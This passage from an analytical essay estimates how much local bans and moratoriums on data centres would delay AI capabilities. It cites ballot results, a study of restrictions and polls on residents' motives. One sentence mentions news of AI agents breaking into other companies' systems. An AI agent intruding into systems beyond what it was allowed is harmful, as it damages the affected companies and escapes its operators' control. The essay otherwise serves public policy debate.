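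Growth in compute may not stay this fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets out a projection in which each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds a year to the time between deciding to invest and having the computers. If growth slows, each blocked data centre will cause a longer delay, because the lost compute will take longer to replace. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, losing 5% of it would cause a 46-day delay.

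Long lead times also weaken the proposal. A data centre can take more than four years to go from land purchase to completion, according to SemiAnalysis, so a vote in late 2026 may block compute that would not have been used until 2029 or 2030. If an AI takeover happens within three years, as Christiano fears, many of the data centres now before planning boards would be finished too late to contribute to it. Blocking them helps mainly if dangerous AI takes longer to arrive. Construction already under way matters more in the short run, but moratoriums generally don't stop it, as Brookings notes.

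### Why compute is not capability

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares models' scores with the compute used to train them, and finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Other estimates differ a lot. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, but estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year from the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The higher figures describe how much less compute a later model needs to match what an earlier one already did, which is probably easier than doing something for the first time.

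Suppose that better methods multiply the value of compute sixfold a year while compute itself grows 2.5-fold. Together they grow 15-fold, and putting 15 in place of 2.5 in the formula cuts every delay by about two-thirds:

| Share of compute permanently lost | Delay in compute | Delay in capability, if research continues at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 1.4 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 7 days |
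| 10% | 42 days | 14 days |
| 20% | 89 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 276 days | 93 days |

The same adjustment brings the 58 hours for an average state down to about 19, much closer to Narayanan's 5 to 10.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders' estimates, he wrote, have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many of the training runs used far fewer operations than that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

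But the right-hand column of the table is too pessimistic about blocking, because research slows when compute is short. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and some improvements show up only in large ones. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, but lists compute for experiments as one of the things needed to produce them. This need for compute is one reason making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15% or 20%.

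*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes this idea further. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues derive that if spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. In a forecasting model like theirs, permanently losing 5% of compute would eventually delay capability by the full 20 days, because better algorithms would also be discovered later.

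Their result depends on ruling out a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more computers. This is a problem for the proposal because many of the people most afraid of extinction fear that kind of runaway improvement, and if it is possible, the computers companies already own may be enough to start it.

Lifland reported an AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI by two or three days, or only about one day for every two to three weeks of waiting. This is a loose comparison for data centres, because Anthropic can still use its computers for smaller experiments during the wait, whereas a company cannot use a data centre that never opens. A block that actually removed several weeks' worth of compute would probably delay dangerous AI by more than this ratio suggests.

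### Training campuses and everything else

Masley thinks most blocks don't affect frontier training, which he sees as the dangerous part of the industry. The dozen or so campuses that do this training often have few angry neighbours nearby, though xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception. Restricting one of these campuses would matter more, but he knows of no block that has affected one. Blocking inference sites makes AI slower, more expensive and harder for ordinary people to get, but doesn't stop the training runs that worry him. He considers this bad for safety, because models keep improving while the public has less chance to see what they can do.

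Kaplan's disclosure complicates the picture of a dozen giant campuses, because it implies that a single final training run does not need one. If a chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about 13,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in three months. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, they need about 26 megawatts. New York's one-year pause on environmental permits applies only to data centres using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings. So a company could train a model comparable to most 2026 Claude models in a building that uses about half the power of the smallest one the pause covers. If residents blocked a planned campus, the company could move the run to another building it owned.

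However, a lab needs much more compute than a single training run uses. It also needs computers for thousands of experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores) and serving customers. When compute is short, the lab chooses what to cut. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times suggests that labs could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total, which would leave less for other work, such as the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Blocking a data centre meant for inference can therefore slow research, though a lab may raise prices or limit customers' use first.

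The line between training and inference is also fading as models do more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude designs an experiment or writes the code for it, the computers are doing inference, but the work goes towards building a better model. Compute that now serves users could therefore be switched to AI research, and Masley's case for treating inference sites as nearly irrelevant weakens as Claude's share of that research rises. Customers also pay for much of the training, so a company with less inference capacity to sell has less money to spend on its next model.

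### When many places refuse at once

Most of the small numbers above come from a single state or a single blocked building. One project can relocate easily because nearly everywhere else is still open, but relocating gets harder as other places close. Suppose opponents block 5% of the world's compute and developers rebuild four-fifths of that elsewhere. The world loses 1% of its compute, and the delay is four days. If opponents block 20%, and sites are so scarce that developers can rebuild only half, the world loses 10% and the delay is 42 days, which is about ten times the delay from four times as much blocking.

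Burke, in *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*, reported that more than 150 towns and counties passed bans in July 2026 alone. Fortune (2026) described a thousand local objections, each reasonable by itself, as adding up to a national constraint on infrastructure. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that a few state bans would not affect AI's progress if the buildings could go elsewhere. That was possible while only Democratic states restricted data centres, but then Texas, one of the likely alternatives, imposed restrictions too.

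The Texas freeze and New York's pause are both temporary, though, and a developer can use the time to line up land, permits and equipment. A year's halt followed by a rush of building reduces compute much less than a permanent refusal does.

Blocks can also leave a company with less money for chips if it has to pay for its own power plant, hire lawyers and hold a site for an extra year. It is less clear whether this scares investors. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) quotes a Wall Street executive who wouldn't give too much or too little weight to any one state, because investors are planning for decades of demand while politics "runs to the next election". Investors who think this way expect other states to stay open. Axios warns that local fights could become national ones, and that the federal government has many ways to slow the industry.

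Technology shares crashed in November 2026, losing some $3 trillion in value. Some commentators blamed the midterm elections, but MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that AI shares had already fallen sharply before the vote, because investors had noticed how little money AI might earn. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and generate only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, voters can claim little credit for any slowdown that follows. Votes may still count for more in a bad market than they did in the boom, because a nervous investor might drop a project over a local fight that would have seemed trivial a year earlier.

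A national halt combined with export controls on chips would be far more powerful than any of this. Masley says he could be badly wrong about the backlash mainly if it builds to such a halt, with controls strict enough to limit China's ability to catch up. A reader replying to Asterisk made a similar point about the Sanders bill, saying that with its export controls it is "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office" is offering. Both measures are needed, because much of the compute would move abroad if Congress only stopped construction, and the chips would go into American data centres if it only controlled exports.

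Even a national halt would have a limited effect. Suppose again that half of all new compute goes to the United States. If a year-long halt blocked all of it and none went to other countries, the world would have 30% less compute, a delay of nearly five months. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* similarly argues that a full-year freeze might delay frontier capabilities only by "a matter of months", since existing data centres would keep running and companies would put their money into better research or into power for later use. Five months is still far longer than Narayanan's 5 to 10 hours, and a supporter of the three commitments could reasonably say that local votes are a way to reach a national halt, though whether they are depends more on politics than on compute.

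Relocation can defeat the purpose of a vote and also do harm. Frontier training is currently fairly easy to locate because it takes place on a few huge campuses that give off a lot of heat. Masley worries that pressure to scatter computers among smaller buildings, or to move them overseas, would make training harder to find and put more of it beyond the reach of American law. This matters for any treaty that relies on inspections, because inspectors would have many more places to check.

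### Who goes without

Bauschard argues that restricting data centres would leave AI to those who need it least. Scarce compute goes to whoever pays most, and he thinks that would be the Defense Department and the largest cloud companies and financial institutions. Small businesses, independent researchers, regional hospitals and school districts would lose out "because they can't outbid Lockheed". He compares this to limiting power station construction in 1925 because of coal pollution. He thinks the rich would still have had electricity, but people in the countryside would have waited much longer for it.

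This argument about fairness is quite strong, but it creates a problem for the compute route, because the companies best able to outbid others include those most likely to build superintelligence. If residents block a data centre and Google responds by outbidding a university for space in another one, frontier AI development has hardly slowed, and the university may have been using its computers for AI safety research. The military could build on federal land, where a county zoning board has little authority.

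Bauschard's two main claims are in tension, though. He says that a project refused in one county will be built in the next, and also that refusals will make compute scarce. Every project that moves reduces the scarcity, so the more he is right about relocation, the less the hospital and the school district have to worry about. If compute does become scarce enough to hurt them, the largest companies will also have to pay more for each computer and will probably buy fewer. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might accept more expensive AI for hospitals in order to slow those companies down, but would want evidence that the companies were slowing down more than the hospitals.

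## What local votes and restrictions have achieved

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, US voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). To reduce extinction risk by limiting compute, these votes must stop data centres from being built, and their record on that is more mixed. Many restrictions cover only future applications, many are in places where nobody had proposed a data centre, and some projects have gone ahead after local officials voted against them.

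### What voters decided in November

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) analyses 42 ballot questions from that day, in 39 places across eight states. Thirty-two were binding and ten were advisory.

| What the ballot proposed | Binding | Advisory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, a moratorium or conditions on developers | 26 | 3 | Voters approved all 29 |
| Permission or support for data centres | 6 | 7 | Voters rejected all 13 |

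The six binding refusals had the most direct effect. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, declined to open a tract of land to data centres, and voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a resolution on negotiations with a developer. The other four were in Wilmington, Ohio, where residents refused to rezone four parcels for a $6 billion project.

Ohio had 21 of the measures in Stanciuc's count. The binding restrictions there included outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and bans on data centres using more than 25 megawatts in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

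In all 42 results, the restrictive side won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%, so no single voter decided any result. Support came from both Republican and Democratic areas. Miklian could match 38 of the 39 places to the 2024 presidential results, and 29 of them had voted Republican. The restrictive side won 79.7% in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump took 77% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, where Harris took 64.7%.

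Stanciuc cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. That is close to the median in the towns that voted, even though people in towns that hold a vote on data centres may well be angrier about them than most.

Miklian's 42 out of 42 and Stanciuc's 40 out of 41 differ mainly because they count different things. Miklian counts only questions specifically about data centres. Stanciuc's total, based on figures from Ballotpedia and CNBC, includes a measure in Harwood, North Dakota, about large industrial projects in general. It also seems to include one in Janesville, Wisconsin, which Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes as requiring voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a former factory site. Without these two measures, Stanciuc's count would lose two states and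 its only result that favoured developers, which would explain why Miklian's count covers eight states and includes no such result. Stanciuc's count would also fall to 39 measures, so Miklian presumably found about three that it missed.

Another count, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes voter-approval rules "written to stop a data center", even if they apply more widely. *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Redbud's total as 45 measures with one exception. All these counts support the same conclusion about public opinion.

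### The towns that voted the other way

The exception in both counts is Harwood, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected by 325 to 105 a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres. Supporters of the measure blamed its defeat on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

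The measure would not have affected the data centre that the developer Applied Digital had already begun building in Harwood. Michael Swartz, the software developer behind the measure, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. By then the mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company.

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer on 1 December, letting the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Opposition had begun only after the developers started clearing trees (Platt, 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). Rejecting the bonds would not in itself have stopped construction.

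In both towns that went against the trend, construction had already begun and the ballot offered no direct way to stop it. Perhaps people see less point in resisting by then, but two towns are far too few to establish that.

Before the Clarksville vote, 46 measures in 2026 had gone against data centres and one had gone in favour, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Clarksville's two bond questions bring the total to 46 out of 49 against data centres. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban above 25 megawatts.

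### Getting a question onto the ballot

With majorities this large, getting a measure onto the ballot is often harder than winning the vote. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). In Wilmington, residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning and filed 1,529 in March. In November, roughly 80% of voters rejected all four rezonings, as The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports.

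The tally of 46 out of 49 leaves out the campaigns that never reached a ballot. Ballotpedia describes several from early 2026:

- In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 signatures when they needed about 5,000.
- In Marana, Arizona, opponents of a 600-acre campus also collected about 2,800, but the town clerk rejected them because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
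- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre.
- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, which avoided a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

In December 2025, a handful of residents of Monterey Park, California, set out to stop a data centre about the size of four football fields. They worked with a local racial-justice group, held a teach-in and a rally, knocked on doors and handed out flyers. They campaigned on electricity bills, noise and strain on the grid. Within six weeks, nearly 5,000 people had signed their petition, and the council imposed a 45-day moratorium.

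The council then put Measure NDC on the June 2026 ballot. The measure amended the land-use part of the city's general plan to prohibit all data centres, and about 86% of voters approved it. The winter campaign was arguably the decisive stage, because the council had already changed its position by the time of the vote. Still, the vote will make it awkward for a future council to undo the ban.

### From a rule to a cancelled building

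News reports often treat a new restriction as a defeated data centre. Miklian separates five outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. A local government adopts a restriction.
2. The restriction legally covers a particular project.
3. The project takes longer.
4. The developer abandons the project for good.
5. The government approves the project on different terms.

A dated ordinance shows that a rule exists. Whether the rule covers a given project depends on the site, the size, the application date and the exemptions. Only years of follow-up can show that a developer has given up. For the compute route, only the third and fourth outcomes matter, and the fourth matters much less if the developer builds elsewhere.

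Birmingham, Alabama's pause on large data centres does not cover the projects people were already arguing about. After a public hearing on 3 March 2026, the city council unanimously approved the 180-day pause, which applies to facilities of 20 megawatts or more whose developers applied after that date. Two projects already seeking permits, an expansion by DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, could continue under the old rules. Independence's pause also exempts a Nebius project that was already under review.

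Councils have a legal reason for such exemptions. A permit gives a developer rights under the rules in force when the council issued it, so changing the rules afterwards risks a lawsuit. Residents of Birmingham gained time to influence future data centres, but the hearing did not stop Nebius.

Removing officials also leaves their earlier approvals in place, as it did in Festus. Piqua's voters banned data centres by about two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor. The three had approved a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts the previous November. The recall will frighten officials elsewhere, but a ban passed a year after the approval may be too late to undo it.

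In other votes, residents seek better terms from developers. In the village of Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters backed a rule requiring data centre owners who accept tax incentives to take out a bond guaranteeing the tax revenue they promised. The bond works rather like an insurance policy. Saline Township got about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes when it settled with the developer that had sued it. Construction went ahead, so the settlement is a loss for residents worried about extinction, though those worried about farmland may see it as a partial success.

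Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, puts "blocked or delayed" investment at $156 billion for 2025 and $130 billion for early 2026. These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones and count both at their full announced value. In the group's first count, covering May 2024 to March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, so 72% of the total was for projects that might still go ahead. A six-month delay to a $10 billion campus adds $10 billion to the figure, even if the company then builds all of it. The totals can also include announced campuses that developers would not have built anyway.

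### Early restrictions and construction

Miklian's study is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether restrictions reduce construction. It combines four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 data-centre projects, counting all phases of a campus as one project. It matches these by county to 603 local restrictions in 445 counties, adopted between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the November vote, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026).

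Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 256 had no data-centre project on record. Their rules may put off developers, but nobody can count projects that companies never proposed. Still, 27% of counties with a project adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one.

Acting quickly seems to matter. Miklian followed 274 counties from before their first data centre project became public. In the six months starting with the announcement, 33 of them adopted their first restriction, compared with nine in the next six months. Residents often have little warning. In 15 counties where local reporters gave the date of a coming hearing or vote, the median notice was 12 days. However, early local news coverage of a project did not clearly lead to more restrictions. Of the 82 counties with early coverage, 11 adopted restrictions, compared with 10 of the 82 without it.

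Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and month of announcement. For 110 of them, a government in the county adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of those 110 projects (16%), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47%).

Most of this gap arose because the projects were newer. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those had existed for ten months at most, while many of the others had had years to break ground. When Miklian compared projects from the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from about 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval ran from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more. The data are therefore compatible with early restrictions stopping or delaying many projects, and also with their having no effect.

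The study cannot yet distinguish between projects that were delayed, abandoned or moved. Longer follow-up will help, because only 15 of the 110 projects had been followed for a full year. The study also provides little evidence about late restrictions, because its main comparison groups projects that faced a restriction after six months with projects that never faced one.

Cancellations also suggest that the restrictions had some effect. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects (22%), compared with 71 of the other 788 (9%). But the restrictions can't account for all 24, because ten of the cancellations came before the restriction. Another six came in the same month, and only eight have a recorded date after it. Opposition may still have contributed to the other 16, since a developer who expects to lose a vote may withdraw before it happens.

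Matching projects to restrictions by county creates another problem. Miklian found 175 pairings of a project with a restriction, but only 39 involved a rule made by the county itself. Most of the others involved rules made by cities, townships, towns and villages, which apply only within their own borders. Some of the 110 "restricted" projects were therefore probably never subject to the restriction, like the exempted Nebius project in Independence, which the study also includes. Such errors could hide a real effect. Removing the Independence project widens the estimated gap slightly, to 8.8 points, but the interval still includes zero.

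### Why protest seemed to make no difference

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organised first, but found the opposite. Of the 110 restricted projects, 71 were in counties with recorded opposition before the first restriction, and 17 of these had started construction. Of the 39 in counties with no recorded opposition, only one had started. After the same adjustments, projects in counties with recorded opposition were only 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than unrestricted projects, while those in the other counties were 20.2 points less likely. The gap between the two groups is 18.8 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

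Protesting does not necessarily backfire. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to fight, but also tends to put the project beyond the reach of a moratorium on new applications. Protest would then be a sign that a project was already well advanced. In the quieter counties, officials may have acted while the developer still had only a plan. This explanation fits Harwood and Clarksville, where many people first took notice when construction was about to start or had already started.

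Gaps in the data could also explain some of the difference. The four sources on opposition cover some areas much better than others, and may not record a dozen angry people at a township meeting. Only one of the 39 projects has started, so a few more starts by next summer would change the result a great deal. Even so, a citizen who wants to stop data centres might reasonably conclude that it is better to ask for a restriction before any developer arrives.

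### Whether restrictions spread

If one county's restriction led other counties to adopt their own, a local vote could affect much more than local buildings. The evidence for this in Miklian's paper is weaker than the "strong proximity spillover effect" its abstract describes.

Miklian measured how often, in pairs of counties where the same opposition group had been active, one county adopted its first restriction within three months of the other. This happened in five of 54 county-months (one county observed for one month) when the counties shared a border, and in 14 of 202 when they did not. The average across all counties was about one in 900 county-months.

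These large differences are probably due in part to timing, because the average goes back to 2017, when hardly any county was restricting data centres, while most of the connected cases must come from the rush of 2026. When Miklian compared counties in the same state and month and allowed for their own projects, the estimated increase was 5.8 percentage points for neighbours (interval −1.2 to 12.7) and 1.4 points for connected counties further apart (interval −0.2 to 3.0). Both intervals include zero, and Miklian calls the result for neighbours inconclusive.

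The records of which groups worked where are also poorly supported. Language models checked a sample of 100 records against excerpts from their sources, and found that the excerpts fully supported the named group's involvement in only seven cases and partly supported it in ten. Organisations also tend to work in counties that are likely to be receptive, and some of these would have adopted a restriction anyway.

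A case from Iowa shows how hard it is to tell whether one local pause leads to another. In July 2026 Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data-centre applications. Seven weeks later Waterloo, in another county that the station serves, adopted a pause as well. Waterloo may have been following Linn County's example, but its residents had also just learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which might have been enough to provoke opposition.

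There is better evidence that towns borrow each other's wording. The Highland County Press reports that nine Ohio communities passed measures in November modelled on a constitutional amendment that the campaign group Conserve Ohio hopes to put to a statewide vote in 2027. A ready-made text saves volunteers a lot of work, but it is unclear whether the nine communities would have acted without it.

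### Borders and higher governments

The developer that met resistance in Memphis moved its project across the state line, which gave the Memphis residents what they wanted but left people near the new site with the same problem. In Miklian's terms, the Memphis site counts as a prevention, although the project only moved.

Miklian points out that the threat to leave, which usually gives companies power over local officials, loses its force when residents want the company gone. This makes local refusals easier to win than one might expect against some of the world's richest firms. But the company can still build elsewhere, so a refusal may achieve little for someone whose objection is to the AI rather than to a data centre nearby.

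A state can also take the decision away from local governments, which is called preemption. In 2025, West Virginia barred counties and cities from enforcing rules that would limit data centres certified under a new state programme. Residents can vote out a county commissioner, but the replacement will have no more power over such a project. Miklian's file of state legislation contains 438 bills on data centres, nearly all active in 2025 or 2026, though not all are attempts at preemption.

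State governments can also strengthen restrictions. The new governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. The governors have not yet enacted the moratoriums and may need their legislatures' support to do so.

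In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small Dutch town, approved Meta's plan to build what would have been the country's largest data centre on farmland. Three months later, before construction had begun, a party that opposed the project won the most seats in local elections. By then the national government had paused permits for new hyperscale data centres, and national politicians were also turning against the project. Meta dropped the plan that summer.

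From about 2021, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin, where they were using a large share of the power. The halt lasted roughly four years. In December 2025 the energy regulator opened the way for new connections, on condition that new data centres provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their own demand. This was a sensible response to concerns about blackouts, but it also let companies that could afford a power station build again.

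## Which reasons turn people against data centres

Ballots don't record voters' reasons. People who voted against data centres in November may have been thinking about water, electricity bills, their jobs, the mayor or human extinction. The proposal asks citizens to vote against data centres because of the extinction risk and to share that reason with others, so its supporters need to know how common the reason is and how it affects people who hear it.

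Worrying about AI, opposing a data centre and acting against it are different things, and a poll on one can easily mislead readers about the others. Someone who fears that AI will end humanity may still welcome a data centre for the construction work, and people who hate the planned building may never get round to voting.

### Worry about extinction

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). This figure may overstate the audience for the extinction argument, because the pollster raised the idea and it takes no effort to say that you are concerned.

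People seldom raise the risk of human extinction from AI themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, roughly as many as mentioned natural disasters, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% pandemics. The comparison with Quinnipiac is rough, because the countries and questions differ and AI has advanced enormously since 2024. Still, many people probably agree that AI could kill everyone when a pollster mentions it, but don't think about it much otherwise.

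It is not clear whether this worry is growing or shrinking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though warnings of extinction became more common. This is hard to reconcile with 73% of Americans fearing for human survival, though differences in wording may explain much of the gap.

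Everyday worries about AI are easier to find. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* describes a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. That survey and one in the spring covered the effects people expect AI to have in 13 areas. People were most pessimistic about privacy, which 69% expected AI to harm and 6% expected it to improve, followed by children's safety online and then jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

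### What opponents say

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In response to a similarly worded question in the same survey, only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

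Gallup asked a separate panel in April to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. Gizmodo's *Americans Would Rather Live by a Nuclear Power Plant* reports from the same poll that 12% of opponents mentioned AI replacing human workers. This was the most common objection to AI, rather than human extinction.

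Other surveys find much the same reasons. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, run by the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, has collected more than 7,300 responses since June 2026. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" to explain their views, while supporters talked about jobs, community and the future. When a Public First (2026) poll made people choose between considerations, they focused on resources and costs. Asked what sort of data centre they would build, they cared most about how much water it used, ahead of how many permanent jobs it created.

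These answers may understate fear of AI. A respondent who types one line into a box will probably give the reason that comes to mind first or sounds most sensible, so a person who is uneasy about AI for five reasons may write only "water". In the Virginia study, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents had considered five factors. Such people may not be able to say which one decided their view.

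Online discussions avoid this problem, since nobody is filling in a form. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 posts about data centres from the discussion site Reddit, along with 102,328 comments. A language model labelled each post as for, against or neither, and wrote a sentence or two explaining its decision. The team then used software to group the explanations for the 243 opposing posts by meaning:

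| Main theme of the opposing posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce water and power | 104 | 42.8% |
| Secrecy and disputes over approval | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political calls for a halt | 31 | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
| No clear group | 5 | 2.1% |

None of the groups is about extinction, but secrecy is far more prominent here than in the polls. In one post, someone asked why the government of New Brunswick, Canada, was trying to attract a 400-megawatt data centre while warning residents that they were close to rolling blackouts.

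The method could have missed some objections to AI itself. The researchers instructed the model to label worries about resources, money or health as opposition, but gave it no rule for worries about AI. The model may have included some posts about dangerous AI in the 57% it labelled as taking no side. Rare arguments would also be hard to detect. If 2% of the opposing posts had been about extinction, there would have been only five of them, too few to form a group. The collection also ends in January 2026, before most of the local restrictions and before the summer's news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

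Among posts opposing data centres, those about Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause drew the most votes and comments, even though political posts were a small group. People seem willing to support a demand to stop building without agreeing on the reason.

### A fight about AI or about buildings

Some commentators think people have a deeper reason than the ones they give. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the largest data centres a "proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself", because they are the part of AI that people can see. It quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers". If this is right, people complain about water only because a planning board will listen to that complaint, and they already half believe the extinction argument.

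Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about data centres themselves. He points to a poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news company, that let opponents write as much as they liked about their reasons. Very few wrote anything he would count as part of the AI safety worldview. He adds that opponents could still become allies, but that you can't infer much about someone's views on advanced AI from their views on data centres.

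Annenberg provides a better test, because it asked about AI and data centres separately in two surveys. Between February–March and June–July, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. (Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose them, as 25% did, which may be why its figure is lower than Gallup's.) The share expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade hardly changed, from 42% to 39%, and the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. A growing dislike of AI therefore does not explain why another 12% of Americans turned against data centres in those few months.

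Heatmap's polls found an even larger change over a longer period. In the first poll, 43% would have supported a data centre near their homes and 42% would have opposed one, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Nine months later, 71% were opposed. By August 2026, three-quarters of the 2,045 registered voters surveyed were opposed, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) links the rise to higher utility bills.

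Brookings' view could still be right even though Annenberg found that opposition to data centres rose while opinions of AI stayed flat. People may have been uneasy about AI for years and only recently directed that unease at data centres, as more of them heard about one planned nearby.

Annenberg's findings suggest that fear of AI is not the main reason people oppose data centres. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed having a data centre nearby at similar rates, 64% of non-users and 60% of the heaviest users. If expecting harm from AI made a person 50 percentage points more likely to oppose a local data centre, the 25-point difference in outlook would produce a gap in opposition of about 12 points, three times what Annenberg found. The groups are small enough that the true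 gap could be several points wider than four, so fear of AI may well play some part.

Gallup's figures suggest something similar. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who were not worried. The question about environmental worry was unrelated to AI.

A survey experiment could show more clearly whether people object to AI or to the building itself. Researchers would describe a data centre with the same water use, noise and effect on bills to two random groups, telling one that it will train AI and the other that it will store hospital records. If opposition is much lower for the hospital records, AI is a large part of the reason people object. A third group could hear that the AI data centre will run on clean power and pay all its own costs. If most of the opposition disappears, people were mainly objecting to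 the building.

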